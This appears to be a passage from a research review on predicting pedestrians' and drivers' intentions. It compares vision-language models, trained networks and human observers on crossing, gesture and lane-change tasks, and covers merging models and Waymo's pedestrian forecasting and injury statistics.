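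Asking for step-by-step reasoning did not help. With the detailed version, the model answered "yield" almost every time and took 3.8 seconds to predict the next second, so its answer would arrive nearly three seconds too late. In one example, the model identified the shuttle and the pedestrian's destination in its written reasoning, but concluded that the shuttle was moving and had already passed, when it had stopped to let the pedestrian cross.

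Azarmi and colleagues found the opposite, that stepwise prompts worked best. They used a much larger model and chose their prompts by testing many candidates, whereas the first-person study tried two fixed wordings on a small model. Either difference could explain the conflict, and neither study separates their effects.

Fine-tuning made the largest difference, raising Qwen3-VL-2B from 0.59 to 0.78. It added a small set of trainable weights and left the model's image-processing part unchanged, so the gain suggests the model could already extract useful information from the video and mainly needed to learn to connect it to the label.

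Information about movement and gaze also helped, though not always. Without fine-tuning, the best model's accuracy rose from 0.63 to 0.65 when it was given the wearer's position and speed, and to 0.66 when a red dot on the video also marked the wearer's gaze. Adding only a verbal description of the gaze direction lowered it to 0.59. After fine-tuning on both the wearer's motion and on-screen gaze, Qwen3-VL-2B was 14.5% more accurate than the small network, so its accuracy was about 0.83.

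The label depends on how fast the wearer walks in the next second, and their current speed predicts that well. The motion data may therefore help mainly because the researchers defined crossing by motion.

A fine-tuned general model does not always beat a small network. On PIE, Vinkestijn and You's fine-tuned model, with 32 billion parameters, had an F1 of 0.55 when predicting four seconds ahead, against 0.62 for TrEP, a small network that uses only bounding boxes and speed. To fit the model on one processor, they had to shrink every frame to 336 pixels across, which left distant pedestrians only a few pixels wide. When they replaced the model with one a quarter of the size, the combined system's F1 changed by no more than 0.02 at two to four seconds.

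Putting a few worked examples in the prompt is an alternative to fine-tuning that takes fewer resources. In *VLM-VPI* (Pu, Xie and Liu, 2026), one open model describes the street scene in words. A second receives the description, a log of how the car and the pedestrian have moved, and some examples from real streets, and predicts whether the pedestrian will yield. In 112 simulated encounters, this system was right 92.3% of the time, compared with 88.4% without the examples and 78.4% for a set of fixed rules. It was right on 21 of 24 real scenes from PIE, but with so few scenes its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 69% to 96%.

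Pu and colleagues also used the answers to control the simulated car, which the studies of trained networks did not do. Across 200 simulated encounters, near-collisions fell from 124 to 33, and the average time to get through the intersection fell from 13.5 to 11.8 seconds. This is encouraging, but simulated pedestrians may be easier to read than real ones. The system also brakes earlier for children and older people, so not all of the improvement comes from judging intentions better.

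### Reading gestures

Interpreting a pedestrian's gesture raises a problem that predicting whether they will cross doesn't, because the gesture can show what they are going to do or what they want the driver to do. A woman who waves a car through, for example, intends to stay where she is and wants the car to go.

Bossen, Møgelmose and Greer (2025), in *Can Vision-Language Models Understand and Interpret Dynamic Gestures from Pedestrians?*, filmed one actor making gestures such as "stop", "reverse", "follow" and hailing a cab. The conditions were easy, with a white wall behind the actor and the camera one to two metres away. They split eight short videos into 62 eight-frame segments, each about a quarter of a second long, and had three open models choose among nine labels. They left out ChatGPT because they wanted models that could run in a car without an internet connection.

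| | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| VideoLLaMA3 | 0.52 | 0.39 |
| Qwen2 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| VideoLLaMA2 | 0.15 | 0.14 |

Qwen2 answered "stop" for 56 of the 62 segments and "hail" for the other six. If a third of the segments showed "stop", always answering "stop" would give an accuracy of 0.33 and an average F1 of about 0.16, so Qwen2's score is no evidence that it could tell the gestures apart. VideoLLaMA2 answered "hail" 53 times. VideoLLaMA3 did better, recognising "hail" and "stop" fairly well, but it confused "reverse" with "stop", which could be a serious mistake in traffic.

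The human score is also an imperfect benchmark. A quarter of a second is very little time to recognise a gesture, which lowered the experts' score, but they knew the whole video and its title, which raised it. The study used only one actor and eight videos, so it shows that these models did badly at the task but doesn't measure precisely how badly.

In an informal trial before the main test, Bossen and colleagues showed ChatGPT-4o a picture of a little girl walking in front of a car with her arms at her sides. The model described her as raising an arm and waving or pointing.

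*Understanding Pedestrian Gesture Misrecognition* (Tran, Yu and colleagues, 2025) examines which real gestures a model misreads. Only 23 of the 346 videos in the JAAD dataset contain an explicit gesture towards the car. The team matched these with 23 videos in which the pedestrian only looked at the car and 23 in which the pedestrian neither looked nor gestured. They gave frames from each video to GPT-4o (the paper calls it GPT-4V) and asked it to answer 0 for no gesture, 0.5 for an uncertain one or 1 for a clear one. They worded the question three ways and took the majority answer.

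GPT-4o recognised the gesture in only 2 of the 23 videos that had one. In 16 of the other 21, the gesture was small or quick, such as a hand raised at waist or chest height, a brief nod, or a wave by someone holding a shopping bag. A human driver would probably miss some of these too, since one nod was so slight that the researcher couldn't find it after repeated viewing. In the remaining five videos the gesture was more obvious, such as a hand raised above the shoulder or an open palm with the fingers spread.

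GPT-4o also gave wrong or uncertain answers for 26 of the 46 videos without a gesture, and most of these answers were uncertain. In four of the 26, the person was doing something unrelated, such as holding a phone or adjusting a hat. In twelve, the person was near the road and looked at the car, and in ten, the person was already crossing while the car was still far away. The model tended to treat facing the car, being close to it or walking across its path as a sign that the person was communicating with it.

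Tran and colleagues also studied GPT-4o's explanations. At marked crossings, the model often reasoned that pedestrians had no need to gesture because they already had the right of way, which could lead it to overlook a courteous wave or nod. The researchers acknowledge that such explanations are weak evidence of what caused an answer, because a model can describe things that are not in the picture. The finding about small gestures is stronger because a person watched the videos and reached the same conclusion.

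If a model misses a wave, the car waits longer than it needs to, but if it reports a wave that never happened, the car could drive forward as the pedestrian steps out. In the earlier example, the car estimated a 70% chance that the woman would let it pass and needed more than 95% before it could go, so a reported wave would have to raise the odds from 7:3 to 20:1. By Bayes' rule, the model would have to report a wave about 8.6 times as often when she was waving the car through as when she wasn't. A model that notices 2 waves in 23, or 9%, could therefore report a wave by mistake in at most 1% of the other encounters.

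### Three-second clips of people together

Trouble with pedestrians could be part of a wider weakness in judging how people in a video are interacting. Popular Science's *AI still can't beat humans at reading social cues* describes a 2025 study of this by Garcia, Isik and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University, which used three-second clips of two people interacting. Volunteers rated each clip from 1 to 5 on questions such as whether the two people were facing each other and whether the interaction was emotionally positive. More than 350 models then had to predict the ratings. The volunteers mostly agreed with one another, and none of the models matched them on every question.

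The language models did better than the image and video models, but they had the advantage of working from captions written by people. A caption such as "two friends comforting each other" already includes most of the social interpretation that the other models had to do themselves. The study tested mainly open models, some of them several years old, and did not include the latest from OpenAI or Anthropic.

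The researchers suggested that the cause might lie in how the networks are built, not just in what they have learned. Garcia and Isik (2025), in *Behavioral Geometric Supervision Aligns Video Foundation Models with Human Social Perception*, have since produced good evidence against this. They showed 245 people sets of three clips, asked which clip was the odd one out, and collected 49,484 answers. They used these to work out which clips people find alike, then checked whether video models represented the same clips as alike.

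Each model's score is the share of variation in people's judgments that it explains. The ceiling is 0.213 because people don't fully agree with each other. V-JEPA 2, a video model from Meta, scored 0.086, and a smaller model from the same family, V-JEPA 2.1, scored 0.058. A language model that compared captions of the clips scored 0.134, better than any of the 14 vision models.

Garcia and Isik then trained the video models on the human answers, changing less than 2% of the parameters and leaving the architecture unchanged. On 50 clips held out from training, V-JEPA 2's score rose to 0.172 and V-JEPA 2.1's to 0.165, both better than the captions. This small amount of training doubled or nearly tripled the scores, so the architecture was not the obstacle. Training V-JEPA 2.1 to imitate the caption model instead raised its score only to 0.123, so the gain came from the human judgments and not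 just from more training.

The retraining used the same kind of judgment that the test measured, so the result doesn't show that the models can tell what people intend. It does suggest that they failed earlier largely because of what they had been trained to do. The 2025 paper *Simple 3D Pose Features Support Human and Machine Social Scene Understanding* argues more specifically that most vision models don't capture the position of bodies in three dimensions, which people use to judge whether two others are interacting. The two explanations are compatible, since a model could learn to represent bodies better if its training rewarded doing so.

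### Tests of newer models

AI companies have replaced nearly all the models in these studies. I found no test of a leading 2026 model on JAAD's clips, first-person crossing video or pedestrians' gestures. The closest test for crossing is Takken and You's night-time one, in which ChatGPT 5.5 scored 79% and people scored 88%.

Gong, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking Ahead*, tested somewhat older models on multiple-choice questions about what would happen next in driving videos. On questions about what the nearest pedestrian would do within three seconds, GPT-5 got 36% right, Gemini 2.5 Pro 30% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 28%. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model, scored highest at 38%. Apart from what looks like a misprint, the scores are all multiples of 1/69, so there were probably only 69 such questions and GPT-5 got one fewer right than Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

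Fine-tuning helped less on pedestrian questions than on others. Gong and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-8B on 18,000 questions from other scenes. Its score on hypothetical manoeuvres, such as what would happen if the car turned left, rose from 5% to 50%. Its score on pedestrian questions rose from 20% to 29%, still below GPT-5's score without fine-tuning.

*Social Intuition vs. Machine Reasoning* (Lorenzo-Louis, Luvison and Ivaldi, 2026) tested 2026 models on a similar judgment away from the road. A robot stood in a public indoor space holding a tray, and the models had to judge whether a particular person would take something from the tray or put something on it within two seconds. Of the 100 people in the test, 25 did, and their clips stopped about one second before it happened. The other clips stopped when the person was closest to the robot, so a model couldn't do well just by ruling out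 people who were far away.

Five people watching the video averaged an F1 of 0.77. Always answering "yes" would have scored 0.40. Given the same video with a box marking the person, Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 0.43 and Qwen3.8-Max scored 0.48. The much smaller Qwen3.5-35B had the best score of any general model, 0.57, when given a single still picture of the person. Its score fell to 0.47 when it was given the video.

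In their written reasoning, the models often reduced the question to whether the person was approaching, which may be why they answered "yes" for many people who were only walking past. Giving Qwen3.8-Max eight times as much room to reason raised its recall from 0.84 to 0.96 but its F1 only from 0.48 to 0.51, because it still wrongly expected many passers-by to use the tray. The human viewers could also use gaze, hesitation and whether someone's hands were full. When Lorenzo-Louis and colleagues removed those cues by showing people only a moving stick figure on a still background, their average F1 fell to 0.57, the same as the best model's.

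## Drivers merging and changing lanes

Most of the judges in the tests so far, human or machine, watched a recording and could not affect the person in it, but a driver joining a highway can influence the decisions he is trying to predict. Suppose a man is coming down a ramp and a woman is driving in the lane he wants. She may make room if he speeds up to draw level with her and keep going if he hangs back, and she may not decide until he does one or the other.

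Many lane changes involve no such negotiation, and they are the simpler place to see which cues matter.

### Indicators, headlights and drift

Drivers signal some turns and lane changes but not others. *Characteristics of turn signal use at intersections in baseline naturalistic driving* (2015) followed 108 drivers in ordinary traffic, who signalled 75% of their left turns and 71% of their right turns at intersections. The odds of signalling were about five times higher on larger roads than on local ones. For a test of human observers described below, Quintanar, Izquierdo and colleagues (2020), in *The PREVENTION Challenge*, collected 615 lane changes on highways around Madrid, of which drivers had signalled 510, or 83%. The team had removed the changes that were hard to make out.

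Drivers signal less often when a lane change is unplanned. NHTSA, the US road safety agency, examined 135 lane changes that ended in a crash or near-crash, taken from a year of recordings of 241 drivers. Drivers signalled 85% of the planned changes to the left but only 24% of the unplanned ones. Someone who swerves to avoid a braking car has no time to signal, so indicators are least reliable for the sudden lane changes that other drivers most need to be warned about.

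Drivers also use indicators for purposes other than changing lanes. *Exploring the Informal Communication of Driver-to-Driver on Roads* (Adedeji and Feikie, 2021) surveyed 103 people in Durban, South Africa, about signals that driving schools don't teach. Of these respondents, 46% recognised that a truck driver may indicate to tell the car behind that it is safe to overtake. A system that treated every indicator as the start of a lane change would wrongly predict that the truck was about to pull out. Flashed headlights are more ambiguous. They can greet someone, warn of danger, ask the driver in front to leave the fast lane or let another car into traffic, so the same signal can either ask for way or give it. Although 95% of the respondents said they understood informal signals, no signal was familiar to more than 71%.

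Drivers also have informal rules about lane changes, as they do about pedestrians at crossings. *Processing of complex traffic scenes for effective steering and collision avoidance* gives the example of a car that changes lanes legally and with ample room, but in front of a faster car whose driver has to brake and resents being blocked. It also notes that little research exists on how drivers infer one another's intentions.

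Movement is a more dependable cue than signals. In *From Correlation to Causation in Lane Change Prediction for Automated Driving*, Manzour, Kumar and colleagues (2026) trained a model on highD, drone recordings of highway traffic, and then changed one input at a time inside the model. Making a car drift right instead of keeping to the centre of its lane raised the model's probability of a lane change by 50 percentage points, and making it close rapidly on the car in front instead of falling back raised it by 45 points.

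When a car drifts towards the next lane, the lane change has probably begun. A slow car in front may be there many seconds earlier, but it only gives the driver a reason to move, and plenty of drivers stay behind a slow lorry for miles.

### People and networks watching the same clips

Quintanar and colleagues showed 72 people 30 clips each, filmed from a car on the highway, with a red box around one vehicle. The vehicle moved left in ten clips, moved right in ten and stayed in its lane in ten. Viewers pressed a key as soon as they noticed a lane change coming, and then chose the direction. *Vehicle Lane Change Prediction on Highways* (Izquierdo, Quintanar and colleagues, 2021) compared their answers with those of several image-recognition networks.

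People got 83.9% of the clips right when an answer counted as right if it came before the middle of the vehicle's rear reached the lane marking. On average, they pressed the key 1.66 seconds before that point, but 1.08 seconds after the lane change had begun, as marked by the first sideways movement or the first blink of the indicator. They predicted only 15.6% of moves to the left and 10.6% of moves to the right before the move began.

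| | Lane changes called before they began | Staying vehicles judged correctly | Average warning before the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 13% | about 81% | 1.66 s |
| ResNet101, trained to predict | 49.5% | 83.3% | 2.69 s |
| SqueezeNet, trained to predict | 70.2% | 67.0% | 3.11 s |

SqueezeNet, the simpler of the two networks, gave early warnings because it predicted lane changes too readily, and it raised false alarms for a third of the vehicles that stayed in their lane. ResNet101 is the fairer comparison with people, since it raised false alarms about as often as they did and still predicted nearly four times as many lane changes early. Izquierdo and colleagues describe the networks' scores on vehicles that stayed in their lane as referring to the original training set, so those scores would be too high if the networks had learned from those clips.

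The people were at a disadvantage because pressing a key takes a few tenths of a second and nobody told them how to weigh an early answer against a wrong one. But they had only one vehicle to watch, and a real driver has several. Even allowing for these differences, the result is the reverse of the night-time pedestrian test, where people comfortably beat the machines. A car's position in its lane is easy to measure to within centimetres, and software tends to detect a small steady drift before people do.

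### How many seconds ahead

The human results help interpret the scores of newer systems. In the Madrid clips, nearly three seconds passed between the first sign of a lane change and the crossing of the line. Manzour and colleagues' model has a macro F1 across moving left, moving right and staying of 95% to 96% in each of the last three seconds before the crossing, 89% between three and four seconds before it, and 81% between four and five.

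If lane changes in highD take about as long as those near Madrid, then the scores above 95% mostly measure how well the model recognises lane changes already under way. *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025), a survey, makes this criticism of another benchmark that accepts predictions until the rear of the vehicle reaches the line, when the lane change is nearly half done. *A Dynamic Scene Interaction Reasoning Framework* (2026) avoids the problem by measuring prediction time back from the start of the lane change, and finds that every method it tests performs worse the earlier it has to predict.

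Scores are also lower where drivers have more to negotiate, such as near highway ramps. In *Evolutionary Physics-Informed Temporal Fusion for Lane-Change Intention Prediction* (2025), macro F1 on the straight roads of the highD dataset drops from 0.95 for predictions one second ahead to 0.89 for predictions three seconds ahead. On exiD, which covers highway ramps, it drops from 0.94 to 0.85. The paper's explanation is partly that drivers near ramps may change plans as gaps open and close.

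Accuracy is misleading here for the same reason as with pedestrians. *Multi-Scenario Highway Lane-Change Intention Prediction* (2025) reports 99% accuracy on highD, but the data contain about 29 cases of staying in lane for every one change to the left and one to the right, so always predicting "no change" would score 94%.

The labels have a familiar weakness too. *Robust lane-change intention anticipation under uncertainty* (Kılınç, Kleikamp and Viti, 2026) describes a system that keeps a running probability for left, right and staying, and multiplies each by how well it fits the latest observation, so that a single odd reading doesn't flip the answer. The paper defines a driver's intention as "left" if and only if the car changes to the left within a set time, from one to six seconds. By this definition, a driver who has wanted to move left for ten seconds, but can't because a car alongside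 won't let her, intends to keep her lane. If that car brakes and she moves over, her recorded intention a few seconds earlier becomes "left", so the label depends on what the other driver did.

### A number for how much a driver cares about others

Merging makes this dependence impossible to ignore. One way to model it comes from Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019), in *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, who borrowed a measure from social psychology called social value orientation. It is an angle, φ, that describes how someone divides concern between their own reward and another person's. With two drivers, the first one's utility is

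g₁ = cos(φ₁) × r₁ + sin(φ₁) × r₂,

where r₁ is the driver's own reward and r₂ the other driver's. At 0 degrees the driver cares only about herself, which the paper calls egoistic. At 45 degrees she weighs both equally (prosocial), and at 90 degrees she cares only about the other person (altruistic). At minus 45 degrees she is competitive and counts the other's loss as her gain. In laboratory studies about 40% of people come out as individualistic and about 50% as prosocial.

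This merging example uses invented numbers, with rewards measured in seconds lost. The man on the ramp has drawn level with the woman and is running out of ramp.

| | She loses | He loses |
|---|---|---|
| She keeps her speed | 0 s | 4 s |
| She eases off | 1 s | 0 s |

If she is egoistic, keeping her speed is worth 0 and easing off is worth −1, so she keeps her speed. At 45 degrees both weights are 0.71, so keeping her speed is worth −2.8 and easing off is worth −0.7, and she lets him in. She starts letting him in above about 14 degrees, the angle where 4 × sin(φ) equals cos(φ).

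Now suppose he had slowed early, so that he could slip in behind her and lose only half a second. Easing off would still delay her by a second but would save him only half a second, so the angle at which she switches to letting him in rises to about 63 degrees. At 45 degrees, she now keeps her speed. She is as considerate as before, but his slowing early has changed whether she intends to let him in.

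Schwarting and colleagues therefore predict both cars together, as a game. They look for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of plans in which neither driver would do better by changing only their own. The example has two equilibria. In one, he goes and she eases off, and in the other, he drops back and she keeps her speed. Whoever commits first gets the better outcome, and before either has moved, it is uncertain which equilibrium they will reach.

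The system can't observe a driver's angle directly, so it estimates it. For each candidate angle, it computes how a driver with that angle would move, compares the result with the car's actual movement, and gives more weight to the angles that match best. It then uses those angles to predict what the driver will do next.

The team tested this on 92 merges into congested traffic on US Highway 101. The baseline treated every other car as an obstacle that stays in its lane. Compared with that baseline, prediction error fell by 5% when the merge was modelled as a game between purely egoistic drivers, by 18% when the model also used the best fixed angle for each merge, and by 25% when it re-estimated the angle throughout. The paper's table lists these as mean squared errors. If that is right, the 25% reduction means the typical error in metres fell by about 13%, because the square root of 0.753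 is 0.87. The baseline was also easy to beat, since it ignored interaction between drivers.

The angle seems to describe how a driver is behaving in a particular situation at least as much as what sort of person is driving. In one recorded merge, the driver in the main lane looked egoistic at two seconds and prosocial at five, when the car dropped back to open a gap. Once the other car was in, the driver looked egoistic again. People's concern for strangers doesn't usually change twice in a few seconds. The team also found that merging drivers were more competitive than other drivers, but those drivers had also merged earlier to get onto the highway.

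The estimate of a driver's intent comes late. In a simulated merge, it was vague until the two cars began to affect each other, then quickly settled on the true value and drifted away from it afterwards. Until a driver has had a reason to yield, her behavior doesn't show whether she would.

### Keeping risk within bounds

In *A model of communication-enabled traffic interactions*, Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2023) propose that a driver settles for any plan that feels safe enough and changes it only when it stops feeling safe. They reject the game-theoretic idea that drivers work out the best response to each other. They argue that people don't reliably maximise anything, that game theory leaves out communication, and that most game-theoretic models offer only a few discrete choices, such as yield or go.

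In the example model, the woman in the main lane initially plans to stay near her preferred speed without much braking or accelerating. Her belief about where the man's car will be at each moment over the next four seconds is centred on where it would be if he held his present speed, and it spreads out with time. The model assumes that he can brake or accelerate at up to 2.5 metres per second squared, so he could be up to about 5 metres from the expected position after two seconds and about 20 metres after four. The standard deviation of the belief is a third of that distance, or about 1.7 metres after two seconds and 6.7 metres after four.

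The modeled driver judges risk from her plan and her belief about where the other car will be. If the risk rises above her personal threshold, she looks for a new plan close to the old one. If she is already braking, for example, she brakes a bit harder, and considers speeding up only if that isn't enough. In the later version of the model, she returns to normal driving once the risk has stayed low for long enough. She predicts where the other car will be without considering what its driver wants, so if he speeds up, she expects his car to be further along.

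Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2023), in *A merging interaction model explains human drivers' behaviour*, compared a model of merging with human drivers' behaviour. Eighteen volunteers, in nine fixed pairs, drove towards a merge point on a screen that showed both cars from above. They had pedals but couldn't steer. They sat behind a curtain and wore noise-cancelling headphones, so they could communicate only through their cars' movement. They were told to hold their initial speed and avoid a collision, and neither driver had right of way. Each pair drove 110 merges.

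Each simulated driver had two risk thresholds, fitted to the matching person. The simulated pairs collided in 29 of 990 merges and the real pairs in 28. The average gap at the merge point was 4.8 metres for the model and 4.5 for people. The model also reproduced the pairs in which one person did nearly all the adjusting, because the driver with the higher threshold waited until the other gave in. Like people, the simulated drivers used the pedals to pick an acceleration, held it and then picked another.

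The model did less well on individual merges. The gap between the same two drivers varied a lot under the same conditions, and the model didn't track that variation closely. Occasionally a simulated driver accelerated, changed strategy and braked to a complete stop, which no human did. The team also took the thresholds from the data they used to judge the model, so the study shows that the model can describe these eighteen people, but not that it can predict a new driver.

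### Telling the two accounts apart

Schwarting and colleagues explain that the woman eases off because she cares that the other driver would lose four seconds, while the Delft account says she feels a collision becoming too likely. Their account can explain why someone opens a gap well before there is any danger. The Delft account better explains why people correct in steps, and why one driver in a pair may make all the adjustments without being any kinder than the other.

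The existing data can't distinguish considerate drivers from nervous ones. Nobody measured how much danger the drivers on Highway 101 felt. In the Delft experiment, nobody was in a hurry and the instructions gave people little reason to care about the other driver's time, so both kinds of driver would have behaved alike.

An experiment could separate concern for the other driver from risk management by changing one thing at a time. It could first give the man more to lose from waiting, for instance by telling both drivers that he earns money for arriving early, while keeping the cars' positions and speeds the same. The woman should then yield more often if she weighs his interests, but no more often if she only manages risk. The experiment could then leave his stakes alone and make his speed erratic. Under the Delft model, she becomes less certain of his position and should react sooner,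 while concern for him gives her no reason to. Measuring people's orientation beforehand with the standard questionnaire could also show whether it predicts who yields. Neither team did this.

An automated car on the ramp may only need to show that it is stuck if drivers yield out of consideration, but if they yield to keep risk down, it has to make them uncomfortable to get in.

### Predicting what others will do if the car goes

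Most recent planners use recordings to learn how drivers respond, without modeling the drivers' psychology. *INTERACT* (2026) points out that most trajectory predictors use only past movement and don't account for what the ego vehicle is about to do. Their forecasts are accurate but have only marginally improved planning in interactive traffic.

Suppose an automated car on the ramp would gain 4 seconds if it went and the woman made room, and lose 6 if it went and she didn't. By the rule given earlier, it should go if the chance that she yields is above 60%. A predictor that ignores the car's plan might give 40%, an average over all the cars that have come down that ramp, so the car waits. A predictor that takes the plan as an input might give 70% if the car draws level and 10% if it hangs back, so the car should draw level. Without that input, a car may predict that nobody will ever make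 room and stop at the end of the ramp. Roboticists call this the frozen robot problem.

*Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions* (2026) explains that the car needs a prediction to choose a plan, but the prediction depends on the plan. Its method simulates how other drivers would respond to each of many candidate plans before choosing one. Both papers use a traffic model called SMART, which generates everyone's movement one short step at a time, much as a language model generates words. *INTERACT* gives SMART the car's own planned steps and has it generate the other vehicles' movements, with no retraining.

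SMART learned from recordings of human drivers, who often accelerate down a ramp because they can see that someone is letting them in. A model trained on these recordings can learn that people yield because a car accelerates, even though some of those cars accelerated because people were yielding. The pedestrian networks that learned from the camera car's braking had a similar problem. SMART's input includes the other car's recent speed, which should remove some of the error. But if the woman flashed her headlights, the recorded driver could respond to a signal that was probably missing from the model's input. If her true chance of yielding to a car that pushes forward is 45% and not 70%, the automated car should have waited.

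Such a prediction can also come true for the wrong reason. Suppose the car draws level and keeps accelerating, and she brakes hard to avoid a crash. The forecast that she would yield counts as correct, although she never wanted to let the car in. An estimate of her social value orientation might classify her as prosocial, unless it gave enough weight to her fear of being hit.

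## Waymo's robotaxis among pedestrians

Most of the predictors described so far never controlled a car on a public street, but Waymo's do. The company, a subsidiary of Google's parent Alphabet, runs robotaxis. By the end of June 2026 they had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, according to Waymo, mostly in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area and Los Angeles. They pass pedestrians all day, and each time the car has to respond, even if only by holding its speed.

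### From tracked people to several possible paths

The car first detects the people and vehicles around it, using cameras and lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses. Tracking software links these detections over time, so the car treats a woman at the kerb as the same person who walked up to it two seconds earlier. A map adds the lanes and traffic signs.

*Pedestrian Crossing Action Recognition and Trajectory Prediction with 3D Human Keypoints* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2023) describes a model that forecasts pedestrians' movements. Li was an intern at Waymo, where most of the team worked. For each pedestrian, the model receives two seconds of past positions, the tracks of other road users and the map. It estimates the probability that the person is crossing now and predicts their path over the next four seconds in three steps.

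1. It lays a grid of points around the pedestrian and samples places where the person might be in four seconds. For the woman at the kerb, these could be the spot where she stands, the far pavement and a point back up the street.
2. It generates the likeliest path to each place.
3. It scores each path for likelihood and drops near-duplicates. In the tests, it kept six.

A newer Waymo report, *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025), studies models that forecast how everyone will move while planning the car's own path. These models generate movement one step at a time, like the SMART model in the merging studies, so engineers can run a model repeatedly, collect different futures and group similar ones. If the woman crosses in 30 of 100 runs, that suggests a 30% chance that she will cross. Larger models did better, including in closed-loop tests, where the car's choices change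 what happens next.

### What body keypoints add

Li and colleagues tested whether a model that already has a person's track also benefits from data on the person's pose. They used lidar to estimate the three-dimensional positions of the person's joints, called keypoints. Keypoints from a flat camera image change with the viewing angle and go missing when one limb covers another.

They also trained the network on extra tasks. In one, they cut a two-second sequence of body positions into four pieces, shuffled them, and had the network identify which of the 24 possible orders resulted. In another, the network had to predict the joints' future positions.

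The main test used 918,049 samples from Waymo's own recordings. The person was crossing in 30% of them, so always answering "not crossing" would be right 70% of the time. The last column gives the distance between the person's true position after four seconds and the nearest of the six predicted positions.

| | Accuracy on crossing | F1 on crossing | Path error at 4 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Track and map only | 0.959 | 0.933 | 0.73 m |
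| With keypoints | 0.963 | 0.940 | 0.68 m |
| With keypoints and the extra exercises | 0.980 | 0.966 | 0.64 m |

The published scores imply that in 1,000 samples, about 300 of them crossings, the first version missed about 7 crossings and raised about 35 false alarms, while the full version missed about 3 and raised about 18. Most of the improvement came with the extra exercises, which suggests that the body positions held useful information but the network needed the exercises to extract it. Pose made little difference for the networks trained on dashcam video.

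The effect on predicted paths is smaller. A version trained only to predict paths had an error of 0.70 metres on Waymo's recordings, with or without keypoints. On the company's public dataset, where people had labelled the positions by hand, keypoints alone cut the error from 0.49 to 0.45 metres.

The label in this test is whether the person is crossing *now*. That is much easier to judge than whether she will be crossing in a second or two, so the 98% can't be compared with ADAPT's 92% or the 88% that people scored at night. The path error is also lenient. A model gets full credit if any of its six paths is right, even if it gave that path a probability of 1%, though a car needs those probabilities to weigh the paths against one another.

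Two of the paper's examples show how keypoints change the model's estimates. For a person in the road who is bending down to pick something up, adding keypoints lowers the estimated chance of crossing from 52% to 20%. For another, who stops waving and begins to turn towards the road, it raises the estimate from 29% to 61%. At the earlier threshold of about 5%, a car would slow for both people with either model, but better estimates would affect how hard it brakes and how soon it drives on. Li and colleagues similarly write that fewer false alarms can help a car drive assertively but safely.

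### One plan for several futures

Their paper stops at the forecasts, and the car must still choose an action. This example uses the earlier invented forecast for the woman at the kerb, with a 60% chance that she stays, 30% that she crosses and 10% that she turns back. Holding speed loses 20 seconds if she crosses, or 6 on average. Easing off loses one second if she doesn't cross, or 0.7 on average. A full stop loses 6 seconds if she doesn't cross, or 4.2 on average.

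Easing off is the best choice, even though another move would be better in the most likely future, where she stays where she is. The car can still stop or speed up when the next forecast arrives. A planner therefore only needs to find a first move that keeps the car safe in every future likely enough to matter, without knowing which one will happen. Because pedestrians respond to cars, those futures depend partly on the move itself, as they do in a merge.

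### Pedestrian injuries per mile

The latest peer-reviewed comparison with human drivers, by Kusano and colleagues at Waymo (*Traffic Injury Prevention*, 2025), covers 56.7 million miles. Waymo reports that over this distance its cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than human drivers would have had, regardless of fault. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), a paper by outside researchers on crashes of automated driving systems, cites an earlier comparison at 7.1 million miles and another based on insurance claims. Both also found large reductions.

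The company has since extended the count to June 2026 using the same methods.

| Crashes with a reported injury | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| One vehicle alone | 72 | 2 | 97% |
| Front of one vehicle into the rear of another | 169 | 88 | 48% |

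Waymo's robotaxis had one pedestrian injury crash per 39 million miles, against one per 2.9 million for human drivers. The Waymo rate is based on only seven crashes, so chance alone could put the true reduction anywhere from roughly 85% to 97%.

Waymo calculates the figure for human drivers from police reports and mileage data for the same counties. It counts only passenger vehicles on the types of road its taxis use, excludes freeways, and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It then raises the figure to account for the injury crashes that never reach the police, which NHTSA estimates at about 32%. Without that adjustment, the expected number of pedestrian crashes would be about 63 and the reduction 89%, so the conclusion doesn't depend on it.

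Waymo (2026) quotes Carol Flannagan of the University of Michigan's transportation research institute, who says that the consistency of the results across cities supports the conclusions. Quartz (2026) reports analysts' caveat that the cars drive only on urban roads the company has mapped beforehand. The comparison also leaves out any crash in which nothing touched the Waymo, because police data on human drivers leave out such vehicles too. For example, if a robotaxi stops for no good reason and two cars behind it collide, neither side of the comparison includes the crash.

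### Modelled human drivers

The human benchmark includes drivers who were drunk, tired or looking at their phones. A comparison with sober, attentive drivers would be useful, but Waymo explains that nobody can calculate their crash rate because nobody records how many miles people drive in that state.

Waymo compares its cars with modelled drivers in simulated emergencies. Waymo (2022) introduced NIEON, a model of a non-impaired driver whose eyes are always on the conflict, a standard few real drivers meet all the time. The model estimates when such a driver would react to a threat and how they would try to avoid it. *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (2026) uses NIEON to test Waymo's system in reconstructions of fatal collisions. It distinguishes staying out of a conflict from avoiding a collision once in one, and covers only the second, so it can't show whether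 a car would have noticed early that someone was about to step out.

In June 2026, Waymo (2026) announced a successor, ReD (Reference Driver), developed with Delft University of Technology. One of the researchers, Arkady Zgonnikov, also worked on the merging model in which drivers act to keep risk within bounds. ReD is based on active inference, a theory from neuroscience that explains behaviour as an effort to minimise surprise.

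*Active inference as a unified model of collision avoidance behavior* (2025), a preprint, models a driver who holds several beliefs about what another road user may do, gives each a probability, and revises them as the scene changes. Suppose the driver gives a woman at the kerb a 5% chance of stepping out. She leans forward, which people do ten times as often when they are about to step out as when they aren't. By Bayes' rule, the 5% becomes about 34%. Surprise builds up as events depart from what the driver expected, and the driver then brakes, swerves or does both. The cycle repeats as the other person responds. The preprint combines this process with evidence accumulation, the idea behind the drift-diffusion model of crossing, and tests it in three very different scenarios.

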